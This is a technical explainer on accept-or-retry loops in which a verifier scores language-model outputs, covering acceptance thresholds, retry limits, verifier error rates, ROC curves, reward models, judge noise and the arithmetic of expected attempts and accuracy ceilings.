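# Using a verifier's scores to accept or retry language-model outputs: thresholds, retry limits and early verifier errors

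## How an accept-or-retry loop works

An accept-or-retry loop checks each of a language model's outputs before returning it. The language model, called the generator, writes an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, and a verifier scores it. The verifier can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a model trained to estimate correctness, or a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. If the score reaches a set level, called the acceptance threshold, the system returns the output. Otherwise, the generator tries again, up to a retry limit, the maximum number of attempts the builder allows.

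The method assumes that checking an output is easier than producing a good one. This is true of a program with a thorough test suite, but less so of a summary of a long report, where spotting an omission can take as much knowledge as writing the summary. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this difference between tasks the asymmetry of verification. The asymmetry can also be reversed, since some tasks are easy to solve but hard to verify.

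### The loop, line by line

```
Given: task x, generator G, verifier V,
       acceptance threshold t, retry limit K

1.  attempt = 1;  prompt = x
2.  y = G(prompt)                        generate
3.  score, feedback = V(x, y)            score
4.  if score >= t:  return y             accept
5.  if attempt = K: stop                 retry limit reached
6.  either  prompt = x                   resample
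    or      prompt = x + y + feedback    revise
7.  attempt = attempt + 1;  go to line 2
```

Line 6 can retry in two ways, by resampling or by revision. Resampling sends the generator the original task again, without the failed attempt. It depends on randomness in the generator, since a model that always picks its most probable next word would produce the same output again. Revision adds the failed attempt and the verifier's feedback to the prompt, so the second attempt can differ even if the generator has no randomness.

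Line 5 does not specify what happens when the attempts run out. A system can return nothing, return the last attempt anyway, return the attempt with the highest score, or pass the task to a person. These options make very different products, and software in ordinary use is not always built to use the cautious one.

### Counting the verifier's errors

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 outputs and is right 60% of the time. That 60% is its pass rate, the probability that one attempt is correct. An imperfect verifier might sort the outputs like this (the numbers are invented):

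| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong output | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The false rejection rate is the remaining 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 80 of 400, or 20%. Accepted accuracy, or precision, is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 540 of 620, or 87%.

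Users of the system experience accepted accuracy, and it does not belong to the verifier alone. Write p for the pass rate, τ for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate. Then

accepted accuracy = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

On harder problems, where the generator is right only 10% of the time, the same verifier still accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it now accepts 90 correct ones and 180 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted outputs drops to 33%.

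Papers use different terms for a verifier's true and false acceptance rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls them true and false positive rates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses "completeness" for the true acceptance rate and "soundness" for one minus the false acceptance rate.

The two errors also have different consequences: a false rejection uses another attempt and leaves the input unanswered only if the attempts run out, while a false acceptance ends the loop and gives the user a wrong output. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to spread attempts over many inputs, therefore counts an input as solved only if the accepted answer is correct, and separately reports the share of inputs that left the pool with a wrong answer.

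Retrying does not correct wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that if the system resamples until the verifier accepts an output, that output's expected correctness approaches the verifier's precision and goes no higher. A stricter threshold can help, but it usually rejects more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots this trade-off.

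### A threshold or the best of N

Many systems use a verifier without a threshold. Best-of-N generates a fixed number N of outputs, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose five outputs score 0.31, 0.42, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.40. Best-of-5 returns the second output, while a loop with a threshold of 0.7 returns none of them.

Best-of-N only needs the verifier to rank attempts at the same problem well, so it still works if all the scores are too low. A threshold also needs a score of 0.7 to mean roughly the same thing on every problem. In exchange, the loop can stop at the first attempt that scores high enough instead of generating all N, and it can return no answer if none does. Much of the research tests verifiers by best-of-N, and a good result on that test shows that the verifier ranks well but is weaker evidence that any particular threshold will work.

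### Checking the answer or checking each step

An outcome verifier scores a finished answer, while a step verifier scores each intermediate step of the reasoning. Researchers usually call the trained versions outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an ORM as a model that takes a question q and a response x and gives p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct. It defines a PRM as a model that gives p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_(t−1)], x_t), the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps before it. The steps written so far are the prefix, and the full sequence is the trajectory.

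A system checks steps by running the same pseudocode once for each step. The task is the question plus the prefix, the output is the next step, and the system adds each accepted step to the prefix.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so the correct answer is 6 cookies each. In this example, the threshold is 0.7 and the generator's first attempt leaves out the fact that each batch holds two dozen. The scores are again invented.

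| What the verifier checks | Text it scores | Score | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4 dozen, so 48 cookies, so 3 each | 0.35 | Resamples the whole solution |
| Answer only | 8 dozen, so 96 cookies, so 6 each | 0.92 | Accepts and returns 6 |
| Each step | Four batches make 4 dozen | 0.20 | Retries this step |
| Each step | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.95 | Accepts |
| Each step | 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.97 | Accepts |
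| Each step | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each | 0.96 | Accepts and returns 6 |

Both runs end with the answer 6. With the answer-only check, the generator writes six steps and the verifier runs twice. With the step check, the generator writes four steps and the verifier runs four times. Which check uses less compute depends on how much a verifier call takes and how many steps follow the mistake. In a thirty-step solution, catching a bad first step saves much more.

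If the outcome verifier mistakenly gives the answer 3 a score of 0.75, the loop returns 3. If the step verifier mistakenly passes "4 dozen", the later steps become 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 ÷ 16 = 3. Both are correct arithmetic, so a verifier that tests only whether each step follows from the prefix will pass them too.

An outcome check can accept a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. Whether that matters depends on the use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests judging outcomes where a reliable and complete test of the outcome exists, and judging the process elsewhere. This rule of thumb is meant for choosing feedback in training, but it is sensible for accept-or-retry loops too.

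Step scores can also be combined into one score for the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them to get the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60, so a threshold that suits single steps may be far too strict for the whole solution.

### SAFE, a loop over steps

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a step-by-step loop for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages of text. The generator proposes one small step at a time. Each step must correspond to a single fact of the form entity, relation, entity that the passages support. The verifier reads the question, the passages and the trajectory so far, then returns a plain-language diagnosis, guidance for the correction, and a label that marks the step as valid or names the type of error. The label takes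 the place of both a score and a threshold. The system allows three retries and at most ten reasoning steps.

One of their traces shows an error that a step verifier can catch but a fact-checker would miss. The question is which of two films had the director who died earlier. The generator's first step states that Chester Withey died on 6 October 1939, which is true and supported by a passage. The verifier rejects the step as "premature attribution" because no step has yet established that Withey directed either film. Its guidance is to identify the director first. The generator does so, and the run ends with the right film. When the generator checked its own steps instead, it accepted the first one and finally answered with the director's name rather than a film.

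Kwon and colleagues tested the loop on 3,000 questions with five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The verifier was a separate, small model of 8 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 11,500 examples of good and bad steps. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no verifier, 85.6% with the separate verifier, and 75.2% when the generators checked their own work. The generators ran without randomness, so resampling without feedback would have repeated each rejected step, and any improvement on a retry had to come from the feedback.

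The nine-point gain may not carry over to other settings. Kwon and colleagues first removed questions whose passages did not contain a complete chain of evidence, and real document collections don't always contain one. The gain was also smaller with stronger generators. It was 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.3 for GPT-5.4 mini, a difference of nine or ten answers out of 300.

### The loop in ordinary software

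Anthropic's official documentation now presents this loop as a standard recipe, with complete code in *Evaluator optimizer* (2024). One call to a language model writes a solution, and another returns feedback with a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. Each retry is a revision, because its prompt includes all previous attempts and the latest feedback. The grading prompt sets a strict threshold, allowing PASS only when the work meets every criterion and the grader has "no further suggestions for improvements". In the worked example, the grader marks the first program's core algorithm as correct but returns the program for missing documentation and error handling. The code has no retry limit, so the loop would never end if the grader always returned another suggestion.

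In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a grading cycle can end in "satisfied", "needs_revision", "max_iterations_reached" or "failed". "Failed" is for cases such as a rubric that does not fit the work at all.

Spring's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a similar loop in Spring AI, a Java library for building applications on language models. A separate model rates each answer from 1 to 4. The example requires a 4 and allows up to 15 retries, or 16 attempts in all. Each retry adds the latest feedback to the original question but leaves out the failed answer, so the method falls between resampling and revision. If the last attempt also fails, the code logs a warning and returns the answer anyway, and the user can't tell that it failed.

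In the demonstration that comes with it, a mock weather tool randomly reports the temperature in Paris as −125, 15 or −255 degrees. The verifier rejects −255 as physically impossible and accepts 15 as realistic, although 15 is just as random. It has no way to check the actual temperature, so it can judge only whether the answer is plausible.

### Where the pattern came from

The parts of the loop were developed separately. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a verifier on generated solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Using it to pick the best of 100 attempts helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with up to 400 attempts and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a verifier on them.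 Using it to choose among many finished solutions solved 78% of a sample of competition mathematics problems, clearly more than using a verifier trained only on final answers. Retrying with feedback came from other work the same year. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write, criticise and rewrite its output for at most four rounds. This helped on most tasks but did almost nothing for mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used one model to act, an evaluator to score the attempt and another model to turn the score into written advice, and repeated the process until the evaluator judged the attempt correct.

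### What a builder has to decide

Setting up an accept-or-retry loop involves four choices, each of which affects the others. The first is the verifier, which can be a test suite, a trained model, or a language model with a rubric. Its error rates limit what the rest of the system can achieve. The second is the threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. The third is the retry limit, which sets how much compute a hard problem can use and how many chances a wrong output has to be accepted. The fourth is where in the trajectory to check. In SAFE, 59% of the errors that the verifier detected were in the first three steps. This seems to favor checking early, but early steps are also more common, since every trajectory has a first step and far fewer have an eighth.

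## Measuring the verifier before relying on its scores

The first example uses invented rates, with the verifier accepting 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A builder needs real rates and can't safely copy them from a published paper, because they depend on which model wrote the outputs and how hard the tasks were. Measuring the rates takes a few hundred outputs and a trustworthy way to label each one as correct or wrong.

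### Collecting and labelling outputs

1. Run the generator that the finished system will use, with the same prompt and settings, on tasks like the ones it will receive. Keep every output.
2. Label each output correct or wrong, using people or a check more reliable than the verifier. The labellers should not see the verifier's scores.
3. Score every output with the verifier, and store its full reply along with the score.
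4. Compute the true and false acceptance rates separately for easy and hard tasks. The generator's pass rate on each task is a convenient measure of difficulty.

A verifier's accuracy depends on which model generated the outputs, because models make different mistakes. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic arithmetic checker over eleven models' responses to *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering problems with fully known working. Of the 189 flagged errors that engineering experts ruled on, they confirmed 171, or 90%. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, they confirmed only 12 of 19.

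The labels used to measure a verifier can also be wrong. To test their own checks, Gull and colleagues had three experts label every step of 300 responses from five other models, without knowing which model wrote each response. The experts then explained in writing each step they had marked wrong, relabelled a few responses blind, and resolved their disagreements on 255 steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.97 for final answers but 0.78 for steps. Measured error rates are therefore less certain for a step verifier than for an outcome verifier.

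The false acceptance rate depends only on the wrong outputs, so a labeled sample is large enough to estimate it only if it contains enough wrong outputs. If a verifier accepts 20 of 100 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If it accepts 4 of 20, the interval runs from about 8% to 42%.

Another invented example shows why easy and hard tasks need separate figures:

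| Tasks | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 171 of 180 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 99% |
| Hard | 20 of 40 (50%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 24% |
| Together | 191 of 220 (87%) | 66 of 180 (37%) | 74% |

On hard tasks, this verifier accepts wrong outputs almost as often as correct ones, even though its combined figures look usable. Some real reward models do barely better on hard problems. A retry loop also involves more attempts at hard tasks than the combined row suggests, because most easy tasks finish after one attempt and the later attempts are mainly at hard ones.

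### The ROC curve, worked by hand

Acceptance rates describe a verifier at one threshold. The ROC curve describes it at all of them. Suppose a verifier scores ten labelled outputs, five correct and five wrong:

- Correct: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50
- Wrong: 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10

Lowering the threshold lets in more of both:

| Threshold | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Accepted accuracy |
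|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 100% |
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 67% |
| 0.70 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% |
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71% |
| 0.10 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 50% |

The curve plots the true acceptance rate on the vertical axis against the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis. Each correct output moves it up by a fifth, and each wrong output moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve, called AUROC, is the sum of five strips, each 0.2 wide and as high as the curve there, which comes to 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84.

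AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The correct output scores higher in 21 of the 25 such pairs here, which again gives 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A tied pair counts as half a win, and ties can be common even on a scale with many possible scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a language model convert pictures of tables into HTML and score its own attempts from 0 to 100. The scores tied on 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs of different outputs.

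AUROC is useful for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't identify a good threshold. If the verifier above halved all its scores, its AUROC would still be 0.84, but a threshold of 0.7 would accept nothing. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A system that can't tolerate false acceptances must operate at the far left of the ROC curve, where this verifier accepts only two of the five correct outputs.

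A verifier can also get a high figure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same problem. Kim cites a 2026 result by Landesberg in which a judge's scores correlated reasonably well with quality overall (0.47), but choosing by those scores captured only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect choices.

### Different verifiers make different errors

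| Verifier | Wrong outputs it tends to accept | Correct outputs it tends to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Valid proofs of the wrong statement | Sound arguments that the generator can't express formally |
| Unit tests | Programs that fail only on inputs no test covers | Programs that break an unstated assumption in a test |
| Trained reward model | Mistakes unlike those in its training data | Valid steps in an unfamiliar subject or style |
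| Language-model judge | Plausible text with an error it doesn't notice | Good work that lacks something the judge would have liked |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, but only for the formal statement. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) points out that a language model often writes that statement, and the checker can't verify that it matches the original question. The same paper notes that substituting each proposed root into an equation shows whether that root is correct, but not whether the generator missed one.

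Simple rules can be too literal. Venktesh V and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

Gull and colleagues planted errors in 120 clean responses to measure what judges miss. They changed one digit of an intermediate value in 60 responses, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule but left every number right, for instance by writing the hydraulic radius of a channel as P/A while still computing A/P. Their automatic checks caught none of the 60 misstated rules, while GPT-5 caught 20, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8 and Grok 4.6 caught 22. The same judges caught 43 to 52 of the 60 changed digits, and none of them flagged a step that was still intact. Misstated rules with correct numbers are unusually subtle errors, but a judge that misses about two thirds of them is not a reliable check for bad reasoning.

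Small judges have trouble even with arithmetic. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, asked a model with 1 billion parameters to check calculations on three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell sharply as they added more numbers. Letting it write and run code removed most of the drop. In their system, a tool therefore first gives each solution a 0 or a 1, and the model's score counts only if the tool gave a 1. This design also makes sense for larger judges when part of the task can be checked exactly.

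### Turning a reply into a score

A proof checker returns yes or no, but a language model returns text that a program has to turn into a number. In one method, used by Kang and colleagues, the model reasons in writing and ends with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its last word.

PRISM, a 2026 method for refining a pool of candidate solutions, builds its score from labels. Its verifier is a language model with instructions to return one line for each step, ending in +1 for a correct step, 0 for a correct step that doesn't advance the solution, or −1 for a step that is wrong or impossible to verify. A last line labels the final answer in the same way. The program ignores the verifier's comments and reads only the labels. It first computes a step ratio:

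r = (correct steps + 0.5 × neutral steps) / all steps.

The verdict on the final answer then decides how r becomes a score. Take a solution with three correct steps, one neutral and one wrong, so that r = 3.5 / 5 = 0.7:

| Verdict on the final answer | Formula | Score when r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 + 0.5r | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.6r | 0.42 |
| Incorrect | 0.3r | 0.21 |
| Missing, but step labels readable | 0.8r | 0.56 |
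| Whole reply unreadable | 0 | 0 |

Under the formulas, a solution whose final verdict is "correct" scores at least 0.5, and one with an "incorrect" verdict scores at most 0.3, however good its steps look.

The row for a missing verdict is risky in a threshold loop. If every step has a +1, the solution scores 0.8 and would pass a threshold of 0.7, although the verifier never gave a verdict on the answer. This is less of a risk in PRISM, which has no fixed acceptance threshold and uses scores, with some randomness, to decide which candidates to copy and which revisions to keep. A builder who borrows the formulas for an accept-or-retry loop should require a verdict before accepting an answer.

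An unreadable reply from the verifier should never count as a pass. PRISM's zero avoids this, but it treats a fault in the verifier as a fault in the solution. A retry loop would then discard a possibly correct output and generate a new one. It is usually better to call the verifier again on the same output, up to a small limit, and to treat the output as unverified if the replies are still unreadable. Gull and colleagues allowed one of their judges up to three attempts in a related check.

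The results should also list the unreadable replies separately. In the planted-error test, one judge gave no reply to 17 of 240 calls even after retries, and Gull and colleagues left those calls out of its counts and said so. Counting them as rejections would have made the judge look stricter than it was. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists parsing success and fallback behaviour among the things to record when auditing a judge.

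### Why 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance

PRISM's 0.85 is not a probability, since its designers chose the constants in the formulas. Other scores look more like probabilities, but often of something other than the solution being correct. For example, the probability that a judge's last word is "Yes" depends on the wording of the prompt and on the reasoning the judge has just written. If that reasoning concludes that the solution is right, the judge will almost certainly say "Yes", even if the conclusion is false.

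Venktesh V and colleagues describe how many developers train step verifiers without human labelling. The developers have a language model continue from each step several times, and label the step correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. The verifier therefore learns to predict whether that model could still finish the problem from there. This method can label a flawed step correct if the model often recovers from it, or a sound step incorrect if the rest of the problem is too hard.

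Even a score that is accurate on one set of tasks can be wrong on another, because its meaning depends on the pass rate, just as accepted accuracy does. Suppose correct outputs receive a score near 0.8 four times as often as wrong ones do. If the generator is right half the time, 80% of the outputs with that score are correct, just as the number suggests. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, the share is

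(4 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 31%.

To find out what a score of 0.8 means for a particular system, developers can count how many of the labelled outputs that scored between, say, 0.75 and 0.85 are correct. Scores for single steps also need this check, because they are often overconfident.

### Good ranking, bad flags: the EngTrace audit

Gull and colleagues used their 300 expert-labelled responses to audit three openly available process reward models. Two, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were trained for mathematics, and the third, VersaPRM, was built for a wider range of subjects. They flagged any step that scored below 0.5, the models' default threshold. In an accept-or-retry loop, a flag would mean a rejection.

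The best model ranked steps well, with an AUROC of 0.825, but only 53.9% of the steps it flagged were real errors. In solutions with a correct final answer, that share fell to 24.6%. Gull and colleagues also chose the threshold on half of the responses and tested it on the other half, but no threshold raised the share in these solutions to 80%.

Rare errors can produce exactly this result. Imagine a verifier that flags 50% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. This is roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 allows if the scores of right and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width. The shares of wrong steps below are invented:

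| Per 1,000 steps | All solutions | Solutions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 200 | 60 |
| Wrong steps flagged (50%) | 100 | 30 |
| Right steps flagged (10%) | 80 | 94 |
| Share of flags that are real | 56% | 24% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but the right-hand column has fewer errors to find and more correct steps to flag by mistake. For 80% of the flagged steps in that column to be actual errors, the verifier would have to cut its false flags from 10% of correct steps to 0.8% while still catching half of the errors.

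The type of error may matter as well as its rarity. Of the 178 wrong steps that the experts found behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips, which a reward model may catch less often than errors of reasoning. The automatic arithmetic checker did better than the reward model on these slips. It found 43% of the wrong steps inside correct answers, and 82% of its flags there marked real errors. A language-model judge, used on the steps that the arithmetic checker had passed, raised 15 flags inside correct answers, 7 of which marked real errors.

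In the right-hand column, a loop that checks each step makes 94 needless retries to catch 30 errors. Of the steps that pass, 96.6% are right, up from 94% with no verifier. Whether this gain is worth the retries depends on how much compute each one takes and how likely the replacement step is to be right. AUROC alone isn't enough to decide this, so a builder should also report the share of rejections that are real errors.

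### The same output, a different score

A language-model judge may score the same output differently on each call. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, had a judge score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average score varied by at most 0.0017 between runs, but between 10% and 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score all five times. *ListQA* calls this highly reproducible, which is true for a benchmark, where only the average matters. A retry loop acts on each score separately, so the variation can change whether it accepts an answer.

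Other tests found more noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but this varied widely by task. About three in ten tasks had no disagreement, while 28% had more than one dissenting verdict in five. Yagubyan's figures probably overstate the noise in a typical loop, because the test used pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality and shuffled their order, which affects some judges.

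Much of the noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared temperatures of 0.7 and zero for eleven judges and attributed 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance to the higher setting. Zero is therefore a sensible default for a verifier, but scores can still vary. Only one of the eleven judges became fully consistent at zero, and Kim found that rankings still changed when the same scoring was repeated at that temperature.

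Scoring the same output several times and taking the majority verdict also helps, but in Yagubyan's data it took 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. Voting can't correct a judge that is consistently too generous, because repeated scoring makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias (*LLM Judges as Raters*).

Noise in a judge's scores makes it more likely to accept a wrong answer in a retry loop than in a single check. Suppose the generator keeps producing the same wrong answer and the judge accepts it on 14% of calls. Over five attempts, the chance that the judge accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. A builder should therefore score each labelled output several times and report how often repeated scores fall on different sides of the intended threshold.

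### Errors that generator and verifier share

A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands something may miss the mistake for the same reason when it checks its work. In Yin's terms, a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because both models' errors have similar causes.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports results on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On one of these tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes when it scored them itself.

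They also had three models choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on each of 100 tasks. Random choices would succeed 42.0% of the time, and perfect choices 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% when choosing among its own attempts. Tmax-9B, a model built from it, reached 55.4%, and the unrelated GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%.

This result is weak evidence for using an unrelated verifier, because GLM-5.2 is also by far the strongest of the three models. Further results suggest that strength mattered more. On attempts by Tmax-9B and by GLM-5.2 itself, GLM-5.2 closed 52% to 74% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while the two small models closed 22% to 47%. So GLM-5.2 judged its own work better than the unrelated small models did. The SAFE experiment leaves a similar doubt. Its separate verifier did far better than self-checking, but it also had special training.

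Other evidence on using verifiers from a different model family is mixed. Kim cites a 2025 comparison by Lu and colleagues in which such verifiers were more useful on average than the generator itself or a closely related model. But in Kim's experiment, judges from two other families did not clearly outperform random choice on samples of 75 to 143 tables. Gull and colleagues used a panel of three judges, and removing the one from the same family as the model under test changed the score by at most 0.006. The judges showed no bias towards their own family, but each accepted 90% to 97% of the wrong steps it saw, excluding those written by one older model.

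When two verifiers are of similar strength, it is reasonable to try the unrelated one first, but its independence still has to be measured. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* includes the correlation between judges' errors in its definition of reliability. Checking independence requires only the labelled wrong outputs. If two verifiers each accept 20% of these and their errors are independent, both will accept the same wrong output in only 4% of cases. If the labelled set shows that both accept 15%, requiring both to agree removes only a quarter of the first verifier's false acceptances.

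## Choosing the acceptance threshold

A stricter threshold makes accepted outputs more reliable but requires more attempts to get one. Two short formulas quantify both effects. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use them in *ROC-n-reroll* to analyse rejection sampling, their term for resampling until the verifier accepts an output.

### Accuracy and the expected number of attempts

Dorner and colleagues write T for the true acceptance rate and F for the false acceptance rate, instead of τ and f, and p is again the pass rate. Rejected attempts don't affect what the loop returns, because it starts over after each one.

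Its answer is therefore correct as often as any accepted output, at the rate given earlier:

accepted accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

The denominator is the chance that an attempt ends the loop, here called a. It also determines the expected number of attempts, E. The loop always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − a, faces the same wait again, so E = 1 + (1 − a)E. Solving for E gives

expected attempts = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

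Each attempt includes one generation and one verifier call. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time and the builder has measured three thresholds (the rates are invented):

| Threshold | T | F | Accepted accuracy | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% | 2.1 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% | 4.7 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 14.9 |

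Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one adds 27 points of accuracy and 2.6 attempts, while moving from the middle to the strict one adds 6 points and 10.3 attempts. The middle threshold is therefore better than the loose one if returning a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth more than about 9 attempts. The strict threshold is better than the middle one only if a right answer is worth more than about 176 additional attempts, which may be true of a medical dosage but not of a film recommendation.

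Choosing the threshold that maximises T − F, known as Youden's index, can work badly in a retry loop, although the rule is common in medical testing. The index is 0.60 for the loose threshold, 0.55 for the middle one and 0.19 for the strict one, so the rule selects the loose threshold, which has the lowest accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same loop and expresses its shortfall from perfect accuracy in terms of Youden's index J. When nothing else constrains the selection, the paper's formula reduces to (1 − p)(1 − pJ/a). Because the formula also contains the acceptance probability a, a low J does little harm if the verifier accepts very rarely.

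Both formulas apply to one task with one pass rate, so using an average pass rate across tasks can mislead badly. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 55% and half have 5%, the average is still 30%. With the middle threshold, the system reaches 94% accuracy on the easier half in 2.8 attempts per task, and 39% on the harder half in 12.9. Overall, it gets 66% of tasks right and uses 7.9 attempts per task, instead of the 84% and 4.7 in the table. The hard tasks use most of the compute and produce most of the wrong answers. In practice, T and F are also worse on hard tasks, so the real gap is likely to be wider.

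### The accuracy ceiling

The verifier affects accepted accuracy only through the ratio T/F. Before verification, the odds that an output is correct are p to 1 − p, here 3 to 7, and acceptance multiplies those odds by T/F. The ratio is 3 for the loose threshold, 12 for the middle one and 20 for the strict one.

As the threshold rises further, T and F usually both shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that this slope, here called s, sets the limit on accuracy:

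ceiling = sp / (sp + 1 − p).

Suppose the ROC curve in the example runs straight from the origin to the strict threshold, with a slope of 0.2/0.01 = 20. The ceiling on accuracy is then 90%, which the strict threshold already reaches. A threshold that halves both rates, to T = 0.1 and F = 0.005, doubles the expected attempts to 29.9 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

The three measured thresholds don't show whether the curve is straight there, because two other curves pass through the same points. In one, a tenth of the correct outputs score higher than every wrong output. A threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong output then gives 100% accuracy after an average of 33 attempts. In the other, one wrong output in a thousand scores higher than every correct output, perhaps because it contains a phrase the verifier always scores highly. The strictest threshold then accepts only those wrong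 outputs, after an average of 1,429 attempts.

This part of the curve is also the hardest to measure. If the strict threshold's 1% false acceptance rate comes from 2 acceptances among 200 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The accuracy of the accepted outputs could then be anywhere from 71% to 97%, even if T and p are known exactly. With formal calibration methods, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps to a stated error rate despite this uncertainty.

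### Why early gains don't predict later ones

The first gains from a verifier depend on the top-right corner of the ROC curve, where the threshold is loose enough to reject only the worst outputs. In the example, accuracy rises from 30% to 56% as the average number of attempts goes from 1 to 2.1. At 4.7 attempts, accuracy is 84%, far below the 118% that a straight line through the first two points would predict, and it almost stops rising over the next ten attempts.

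Dorner and colleagues show that, for any accuracies measured up to some compute budget short of the maximum, there are two verifiers that would produce exactly those results, but with more compute, accuracy would rise to 100% with one and fall to zero with the other. Accuracy cannot fall as the threshold rises if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, because a higher score then always indicates at least as good a chance of being correct. Even then, accuracy that has been rising could stop improving or eventually reach 100%.

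Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a simple way in which concavity fails. Suppose correct outputs score higher on average, but the scores of wrong outputs are more spread out. When best-of-N compares only a few outputs, the averages decide and accuracy improves. With many outputs, the extremes decide, and the highest score increasingly belongs to a wrong output. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

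n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With invented scores averaging 7 for correct outputs and 4 for wrong ones, and standard deviations of 1 and 2, n* is about 90.

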